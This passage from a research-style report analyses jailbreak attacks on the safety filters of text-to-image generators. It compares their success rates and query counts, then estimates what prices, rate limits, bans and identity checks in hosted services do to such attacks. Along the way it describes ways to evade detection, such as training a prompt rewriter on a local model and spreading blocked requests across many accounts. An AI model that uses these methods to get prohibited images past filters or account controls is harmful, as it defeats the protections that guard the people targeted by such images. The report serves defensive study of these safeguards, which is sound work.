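In tests on the DALL·E substitute, UPAM produced the intended picture for 38.4% of prompts. The first stage alone reached 23.3%. The second stage alone reached 0.2%, because the target hardly ever returned a picture to learn from. Among these studies, the 23.3% figure is the closest to a success rate for hard-label feedback on a generator, although it also depends on the language model's existing knowledge of what words mean.

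Peng and colleagues expected prohibited content to be most common just inside the boundary, so once requests pass, they steer the language model back towards the boundary. Without this step, the success rate fell only from 38.4% to 35.8%.

TCBS also searches near filter boundaries, but it isn't a hard-label attack. It reads a score from Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, which compares each picture with 17 unsafe concepts. If simᵢ is the picture's similarity to concept i and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept, then

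score = Σ max(simᵢ − tᵢ, 0).

The method uses extra queries on prompts whose pictures the checker barely blocks. It needs the checker's score and the picture's resemblance to the intended content to choose these prompts. A hosted service would normally withhold both for a blocked picture.

The score matters less to the attack than the text filter's yes-or-no answers. With full feedback, at least one of four pictures succeeded for 29.5% of prompts. This fell to 23.5% when Liu and colleagues removed the image checker's feedback and to 13.5% when they removed the text filter's. The attack would therefore still work without the score, but the attacker would need to know which filter had refused a request.

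CRACK runs its own filters to guess why the target might refuse a prompt. Wen and colleagues say a prompt that passes these filters will probably pass the target's too, but success rates varied by target. The rate reached 99.3% in one test on Stable Diffusion, where the target's filter was based on a public word list that the paper also cites for CRACK's own word filter. On DALL·E 3, whose filters are unknown, the rate was 39% to 49%.

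### Query counts that measure different things

Wen and colleagues report six queries per prompt for CRACK, compared with the 40 they measured for SneakyPrompt in the case where it needed the most. They define a query as a request to the image model, but they get six by counting two evaluations by CRACK's own agents in each of three rounds. The number of requests CRACK sends to the generator is therefore unclear, and so is the size of its apparent improvement over SneakyPrompt.

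The number of queries SneakyPrompt needs varies widely. The ten successful examples that Yang and colleagues print took between 1 and 39 queries. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran it against three filters on SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, and measured averages from 2.07 to 10.5 queries. A word list usually took the fewest queries to get past. A single query count would therefore mean little without the filter and the prompts.

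TCBS averages 532 queries with a limit of 1,000. Liu and colleagues also compared three methods, each limited to 100 queries, on 30 prompts. At least one of four pictures succeeded for 60.0% of prompts with TCBS, 56.6% (one prompt fewer) with the earlier HTS-Attack and 36.7% with SneakyPrompt.

UPAM reports running time instead of the number of queries. Its trained model rewrites a prompt in about five seconds, but that figure excludes the requests made during training.

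The query totals for TCBS and CRACK combine flagged and allowed queries, so converting them into a number of accounts requires guessing what share was flagged. At seven flags per account, one prompt would use up 38 accounts if half of TCBS's 532 queries were flagged, and eight if a tenth were.

### From 21% to 73% for the same attack

Two of the studies tested SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3. Wen and colleagues report success rates of 21% to 26%, depending on the prompts. Liu and colleagues report 33.3% with one picture per prompt and 73.3% when a success on any of four pictures counted.

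Extra pictures explain much of this difference, but Liu and colleagues also used only 30 prompts and apparently reused wording found on Stable Diffusion instead of searching on DALL·E 3. They also tested human-written prompts from an existing collection, which required no search. These succeeded 33.3% of the time with one picture, the same as SneakyPrompt, and 60.0% with four. TCBS succeeded 56.7% of the time with one picture and 73.3% with four. Its lead over the human-written prompts with four pictures is four prompts out of 30, and the human-written prompts asked for different pictures than the TCBS prompts did.

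On Stable Diffusion with a text filter and the built-in image checker, TCBS succeeded for 22.0% of prompts with one picture per prompt and 52.5% with four. If every picture had an independent 22% chance of success, four would give 63%. The actual rate is lower because some prompts are less likely to succeed than others, and a text filter that rejects a prompt once rejects it every time. With a stricter text filter, which stopped 55% of the prompts, the rates fell to 13.5% and 29.5%.

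The measured success rate also depends on which classifier judges the images. The 52.5% comes from Q16, which looks for many kinds of inappropriate content. A second detector found prohibited content for only 31.0% of the same prompts. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by treating ten harmless subjects, such as boats, kites and pizza, as prohibited. They counted an attack as successful if another model could pick the correct description of the picture out of 100. This is a clearer test, but it replaces a real safety filter with one built for the experiment.

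CRACK's success rates on Stable Diffusion ranged from 74% to 99% across five added filters, although two of the results are ten points lower in Wen and colleagues' text than in their table. They also resubmitted prompts that had already worked, and on DALL·E 3 only 22% to 25% worked again. A search that stops at its first success tends to select lucky attempts, so the number of queries needed for one success can make a prompt look more reliable than it is.

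### Training once instead of searching each time

Jiang and colleagues' method, PromptTune, trains a language model to rewrite a prohibited prompt in one attempt. They call it query-free because it doesn't need to search again for each new prompt. If it needed no queries beyond that one attempt, limits on repeated queries would do little to stop it.

But the training takes about 132,000 queries, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They started with 66,000 prompts, had the language model write two versions of each, and sent both to the target to see which worked better. They also tested a basic version of the attack that uses the language model without this training and sends no queries in advance. The table shows the share of prompts that passed each filter across three collections.

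| Filter | Original prompts | Basic version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 9–46% | 70–91% | 97–100% |
| Text classifier | 10–15% | 23–29% | 70–83% |
| Image classifier | 18–53% | 59–75% | 66–85% |

These rates count every prompt that passed, whether or not the picture showed the intended content. Training helped most against the text classifier. It added only 2 to 11 percentage points against the image classifier, the only filter that runs after the generator.

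In the filter test where SneakyPrompt needed the most queries, 10.5 per prompt, PromptTune saves 9.5 queries per prompt and makes up for its training queries after about 14,000 prompts. If SneakyPrompt needs only 2.07 queries, this takes about 123,000 prompts. The training would also be hard to hide. If the text classifier blocked training prompts at the same rate as prompts from the basic version in the test, it would flag about 97,000 queries, enough to use up almost 14,000 accounts at seven flags each.

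An attacker can avoid those flags by training on a local model, as Jiang and colleagues did with SDXL-Turbo. One person can also do the training and share the result. Everyone else then needs only an attempt or two per picture, so query limits would hardly affect them. Their success rate would depend on how closely the hosted service's filters resemble the ones used in training, which the tests on SDXL-Turbo don't measure.

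Jiang and colleagues also used the trained model's output as SneakyPrompt's first attempt, and the average number of queries against the three filters fell to between 1.00 and 3.60.

### What evidence from classifiers leaves open

No published study seems to have run a pixel-space boundary attack through a hosted image generator using only blocked-or-allowed answers. An editing service would be the natural place to try one, because the user uploads the pixels.

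The experiments on classifiers show that hiding an image checker's scores doesn't prevent this kind of attack when the attacker can submit pictures directly. Debenedetti and colleagues extended that finding from research models to a commercial detector of sexual images, although the changes to the pictures were visible. But that detector classified the uploaded file itself, whereas an editing service redraws the picture before the output is checked, which may erase the small changes that the attack depends on.

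The query counts don't apply to image generators either. HopSkipJump's figure of 1,752 queries on a ResNet-50 holds only if the same picture always gets the same answer. If random seeds made the answers as noisy as in the earlier example where gradient estimates took 64 times as many queries, the total would exceed 100,000. Larger steps could reduce that number, but only a test on a generator could show how large they can be before the boundary's curvature or the redrawing spoils the estimate.

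An attacker who writes prompts has an easier goal than one who attacks a classifier, so generators are not harder to attack overall. Any picture with the prohibited content will do, however different it looks from the blocked one. In Wen and colleagues' test with three filters, random rewording would take 250 tries on average, without using any information from failed attempts. By comparison, RayS, one of the most efficient attacks on classifiers, typically took 328 queries to find a small enough change to an ImageNet picture.

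## 2025–2026: rate limits, account bans and prices in hosted services

Getting past Wen and colleagues' three filters takes an average of 250 random rewordings, which would cost about $6 at 2.5 cents a picture, a typical price in late 2026. Since price alone won't stop such an attack, providers also limit how fast customers can send requests, which slows the attack, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules, which limits the number of flags per account. Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another, so some providers also check identities or look for links between accounts.

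### A few cents per picture

As of December 2026, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for its GPT-Image-2.6 models. Tokens are its units for measuring a model's input and output. In its price calculator's example, a picture takes 824 tokens and costs 2.472 cents, not counting the prompt. Grida's *GPT Image 2.5*, a guide from September 2026, repeats OpenAI's estimates that a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture from the previous version cost about 1.3 cents at medium quality and 5.3 cents at high quality.

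OpenAI also charges for pictures uploaded for editing, at $8 per million tokens on its November 2026 price list. A boundary-following attack on an editing service would incur this charge with every query, because each query uploads a slightly different picture.

xAI's Grok Imagine cost $0.02 a picture on September 4, 2026, according to a price tracker, AnotherWrapper's *Grok Imagine Image Pricing* (2026). An earlier xAI model cost $0.07, as AIChief's *xAI Launches API for Image Generation* reported, so the price of 10,000 queries fell from $700 to $200. For Google, RapidDev's *Imagen 4 API Rate Limits, Pricing & Performance (July 2026)* (2026) gives $0.02 to $0.06 a picture for Imagen 4, which Google was then replacing with a Gemini model.

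Some providers don't charge for refusals. Black Forest Labs bills only for requests that produce a picture, under the policy it updated in June 2026. Luma AI, which makes image and video models, refunds a user's credits when its moderation filter stops a request, according to Manoila's December 2025 help page, *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?* OpenAI's policy is less clear. In an undated complaint on its developer forum, one customer claimed that the company charged nothing for a prompt it refused but did charge for a picture it generated and then blocked.

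Not charging for refusals is fair to honest customers, but it also means that attackers pay nothing for blocked queries. This reverses the monetary part of Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula, because a flagged query then costs less than an allowed one. On a ResNet-50, the original RayS typically sent 84 allowed queries, which would cost about $2.10 at OpenAI's example price. The line-search version caused fewer than half as many flags but sent 287 allowed queries, at a cost of about $7.10. An attacker would still prefer the line-search version if flags counted towards a ban, because a new account can easily cost more than the $5 difference.

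### Pictures per minute

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* gives that model's limits as of November 2026. Customers in the lowest paid tier can make 20 pictures a minute, those in the middle tier 150 and those in the highest 250. There is no free tier. A customer's tier depends on how much credit they have bought in total. Respan, a software vendor, lists the thresholds as $5, $100 and $500. OpenAI moves customers up automatically, so the limits slow new customers more than big spenders.

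Rate limits, like prices, have become less of an obstacle. In February 2026, OpenAI listed a limit of five images a minute for *GPT Image 1.5* on the lowest paid tier; the later figure was 20. OpenAI publishes no general limit for some newer models. For *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, from September 2026, it refers customers to the limits in their account settings.

OpenAI applies its rate limits to organizations and projects, not to individual users. All users of an app therefore share its limit, and one attacker can use up capacity that the others need. Unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit, so even a free refusal may slow the attacker down. OpenAI advises developers to set a usage limit for each user and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

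xAI's limit is much looser. A reseller's listing, *Grok-Imagine-Image* (2026), gave it as up to five requests per second in January 2026. What a provider counts also matters. The earlier xAI model had the same limit of five requests per second but returned up to ten pictures per request, or 50 pictures a second. OpenAI's limit counts pictures, so asking for several at once doesn't get around it.

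According to Google's *Rate limits*, the limits apply to a whole project, so a developer can't raise them by creating more access keys. As of July 2026, Google also limited how much some customers could spend in any ten-minute period. A spending limit slows a series of blocked requests only if the provider charges for them.

Google publishes fewer rate limits for developers than OpenAI does. In July 2026, RapidDev found no stable figures for Imagen 4, only a quota that each customer could look up. In an undated forum post, *Undocumented rate limits for Gemini image generation (~2-5 RPM)*, a developer measured about two requests a minute on two Gemini image models and asked Google for the official limit. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days, but the measurement comes from one project. Google has published exact daily image limits for Gemini app users, according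 to Search Engine Journal's *Google Publishes Exact Gemini Usage Limits Across All Tiers*.

### What 300, 2,000 and 10,000 queries would cost

The next table applies OpenAI's and xAI's prices and rate limits to attacks of three sizes. The OpenAI figures combine the example price for GPT-Image-2.6 with the lowest rate limit for paid accounts for GPT-Image-2, because this report doesn't have both figures for any one OpenAI model. The xAI figures come from the price tracker and the reseller.

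The expected blocks are based on the attacks closest to each size in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50: RayS (74% of queries flagged), the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump (54%) and OPT (51%).

| Queries | Expected blocks | OpenAI, cost | OpenAI, time | xAI, cost | xAI, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 220 | $7 | 15 minutes | $6 | 1 minute |
| 2,000 | 1,090 | $49 | 1.7 hours | $40 | 7 minutes |
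| 10,000 | 5,110 | $247 | 8.3 hours | $200 | 33 minutes |

The costs apply only if the provider charges for every request. If refusals were free, the OpenAI figures would fall to about $2, $23 and $121.

These query counts come from classifiers and may not hold for image generators. With noisy answers, as in the earlier example, HopSkipJump could need more than 100,000 queries. At the same prices and speeds, 100,000 queries would cost about $2,500 and take three and a half days at OpenAI, or $2,000 and less than six hours at xAI. A determined attacker could manage either, but the queries would also produce about 54,000 blocks, which are a much bigger obstacle if the provider acts on them.

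The share of blocked queries may also differ for prompts. At the rates Jiang and colleagues measured for their basic attack against a word list, 300 queries would cause 27 to 90 blocks instead of 220.

The table's times are also minimums, because they assume that the attacker always sends requests at the maximum rate. OpenAI warns that a complex prompt can take up to two minutes, so an attack that waits for each answer before choosing the next query could need up to ten hours for 300 queries and two weeks for 10,000. The delay slows HopSkipJump less, because most of its queries are random checks that don't depend on one another and can run at the same time. Binary searches and RayS's flips have to run in order, so image generation time may slow them more than the official rate limit does.

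### What happens after repeated violations

According to OpenAI's account policy as of November 2026, an attempt to bypass a safety filter can lead to a warning. OpenAI can also suspend an account temporarily, and if violations continue, it can restrict the account further or close it permanently. The policy doesn't state how many violations lead to each penalty.

This makes it hard for an attacker to plan, but honest customers can't tell how close they are to losing an account either.

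If OpenAI closed an account at seven flags, the point at which Meta stops a user from posting for a day, an attack with 220 blocks would use up 32 accounts. If each account needed $5 of credit to enter the lowest paid tier and lost the unused credit when it closed, the attacker would spend $160 on accounts, although the pictures cost only $7. An attack with 5,110 blocks would need 730 accounts and $3,650. Bans would therefore raise the cost of an attack by a factor of 15 or more, even if new accounts needed only a small deposit.

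A ban also has to come quickly. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, as of November 2026, says that if an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, a text model, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. These rules mainly concern biology and chemistry, and OpenAI may act faster on pictures. But a similar grace period for an image model would give an attacker far too long, because a customer in the lowest paid tier could make more than 200,000 pictures in a week. Seven days is a reasonable time to find one bad user among thousands, but an automatic pause after a certain number of flags could stop the attack in the meantime.

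*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026), a paper led by the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an attack using one bit of feedback per query could defeat deployed text classifiers but raised many flags. It recommended monitoring batches of requests as well as single ones.

The simplest batch monitoring for an image service is a running count of each account's flags. An attacker who spreads 220 blocks over 220 accounts would cause only one flag on each, so each account would look like that of an ordinary user who had one request refused. To detect the attack, the provider has to combine the accounts' records, either by comparing requests, as in similarity detection, or by finding out that the accounts belong to the same person.

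### One person, one account

OpenAI requires some customers to prove their identity before using certain products. As of November 2026, its *API Organization Verification* process requires an original government-issued identity document and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and someone who tries to verify several may lose access.

The rule was looser in April 2025, when Singh (2025) reported in *Business Standard* that one identity document could verify one organization every 90 days. One person could then have verified 32 accounts in a little under eight years. Under the newer rule, the attacker would need documents from 32 people. Borrowing, buying or stealing them is still possible, but it is more difficult and more serious than paying another $5.

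An identity check protects an image model only if the provider requires it for that model. OpenAI required one for gpt-image-1, as an error message in the forum thread *Organization verification error* shows, but shut that model down in October 2026. OpenAI's current verification rules apply to "certain products, features, models, or programs" without naming them.

Verification identifies the developer who runs an app, but an attacker may be one of the app's users. All the users' requests reach OpenAI under the developer's organization. To tell users apart, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address, to every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains that this lets the company trace misuse to one person and makes it less likely that the whole organization loses access. The identifier is optional and is available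 for image requests.

In the GPT-5 system, OpenAI can block an identifier from all future requests. But a blocked user who signs up with a new email address would get a new identifier, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to prevent this. The cap on flags therefore depends on the app with the weakest sign-up checks. A large platform may be able to connect the two accounts through phone numbers and payment records, but a small app that asks only for an email address probably can't.

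### Grok's switch to paying users

X's response to misuse of Grok in January 2026 shows that requiring payment does little by itself. People had been using the chatbot to make deepfakes of others without their consent, and the company restricted image generation to paying users. Ashley St Clair, one of the people targeted, told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was "not effective at all" and that many of the accounts making pictures of her already belonged to verified users.

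At $8 a month per account, the 32 accounts in the earlier example would cost $256 if X closed each one after a few violations. If it didn't, an abuser could keep using the same account for $8. Investigators could also trace a paid account through its payment record, but only after the harm had happened. St Clair objected that the change left victims to report the pictures and the police to find whoever made them.

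The case provides no evidence about hard-label attacks, since nothing St Clair described suggests that these users had to search for gaps in a filter. It also rests on one victim's description of who was targeting her, with no count of the accounts before and after the change. But it does show how a provider can require a valid card without knowing whether an account's owner will misuse the service.

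St Clair also said that X removed her verified status after she spoke out about the abuse, without telling her or refunding her subscription. She said some of the people abusing her were verified.

### Honest users who trigger filters

A limit on flags is hardest on people whose ordinary work comes close to what a filter prohibits, such as medical illustrators or artists who draw nudes. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of an illustrator's pictures, they would reach seven flags after 140 pictures on average. At OpenAI's example price, those pictures would cost about $3.50. A provider can protect such customers by raising the limit, but that also allows attackers more flags.

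In *API Issue*, a 2026 forum thread, a developer complained that GPT-Image-2 refused requests as sexual content even though they always succeeded in ChatGPT. The developer had asked for six pictures and received only an error indicating that the block occurred at the output stage, so they could not check whether the filter was right.

The consequences can also affect people who did nothing wrong. In an older thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer with thousands of users received a warning from OpenAI. They expected to need more than 14 days to find and fix the problem, and feared losing the models they had trained on the service. Safety identifiers would help in such a case only if the developer had added them before the warning.

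Customers can ask OpenAI to review a warning, suspension or closure, though it doesn't promise to restore the account. Other mistakes are harder to correct, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual safety identifier, and its staff can't override a failed identity check or give further details about the decision. In the thread *Organization could not be verified*, one customer said they had emailed support several times without learning why they were refused or when they could try again. OpenAI also refused to let them try a different government document. Allowing only one attempt per person makes it harder to collect accounts, but it leaves an honest person with an unreadable document few other options.

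These complaints don't show how often OpenAI makes such mistakes. People who pass a check have little reason to write about it, and forum readers can't see the requests that led to a warning. A provider could publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this would give only a lower limit on the number of wrongful bans, because some people with a good case never appeal.

A hosted service isn't making a mistake when it flags red-teamers, who look for a system's weaknesses so that its owner can fix them. Their requests may look exactly like an attacker's. Davies and colleagues' work depended on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans.

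OpenAI has a special access programme that gives life sciences researchers a less restricted version of its services. A similar programme for image models would let a tester collect thousands of flags on a known account, and the provider could then treat the same pattern on any other account as a reason to act.
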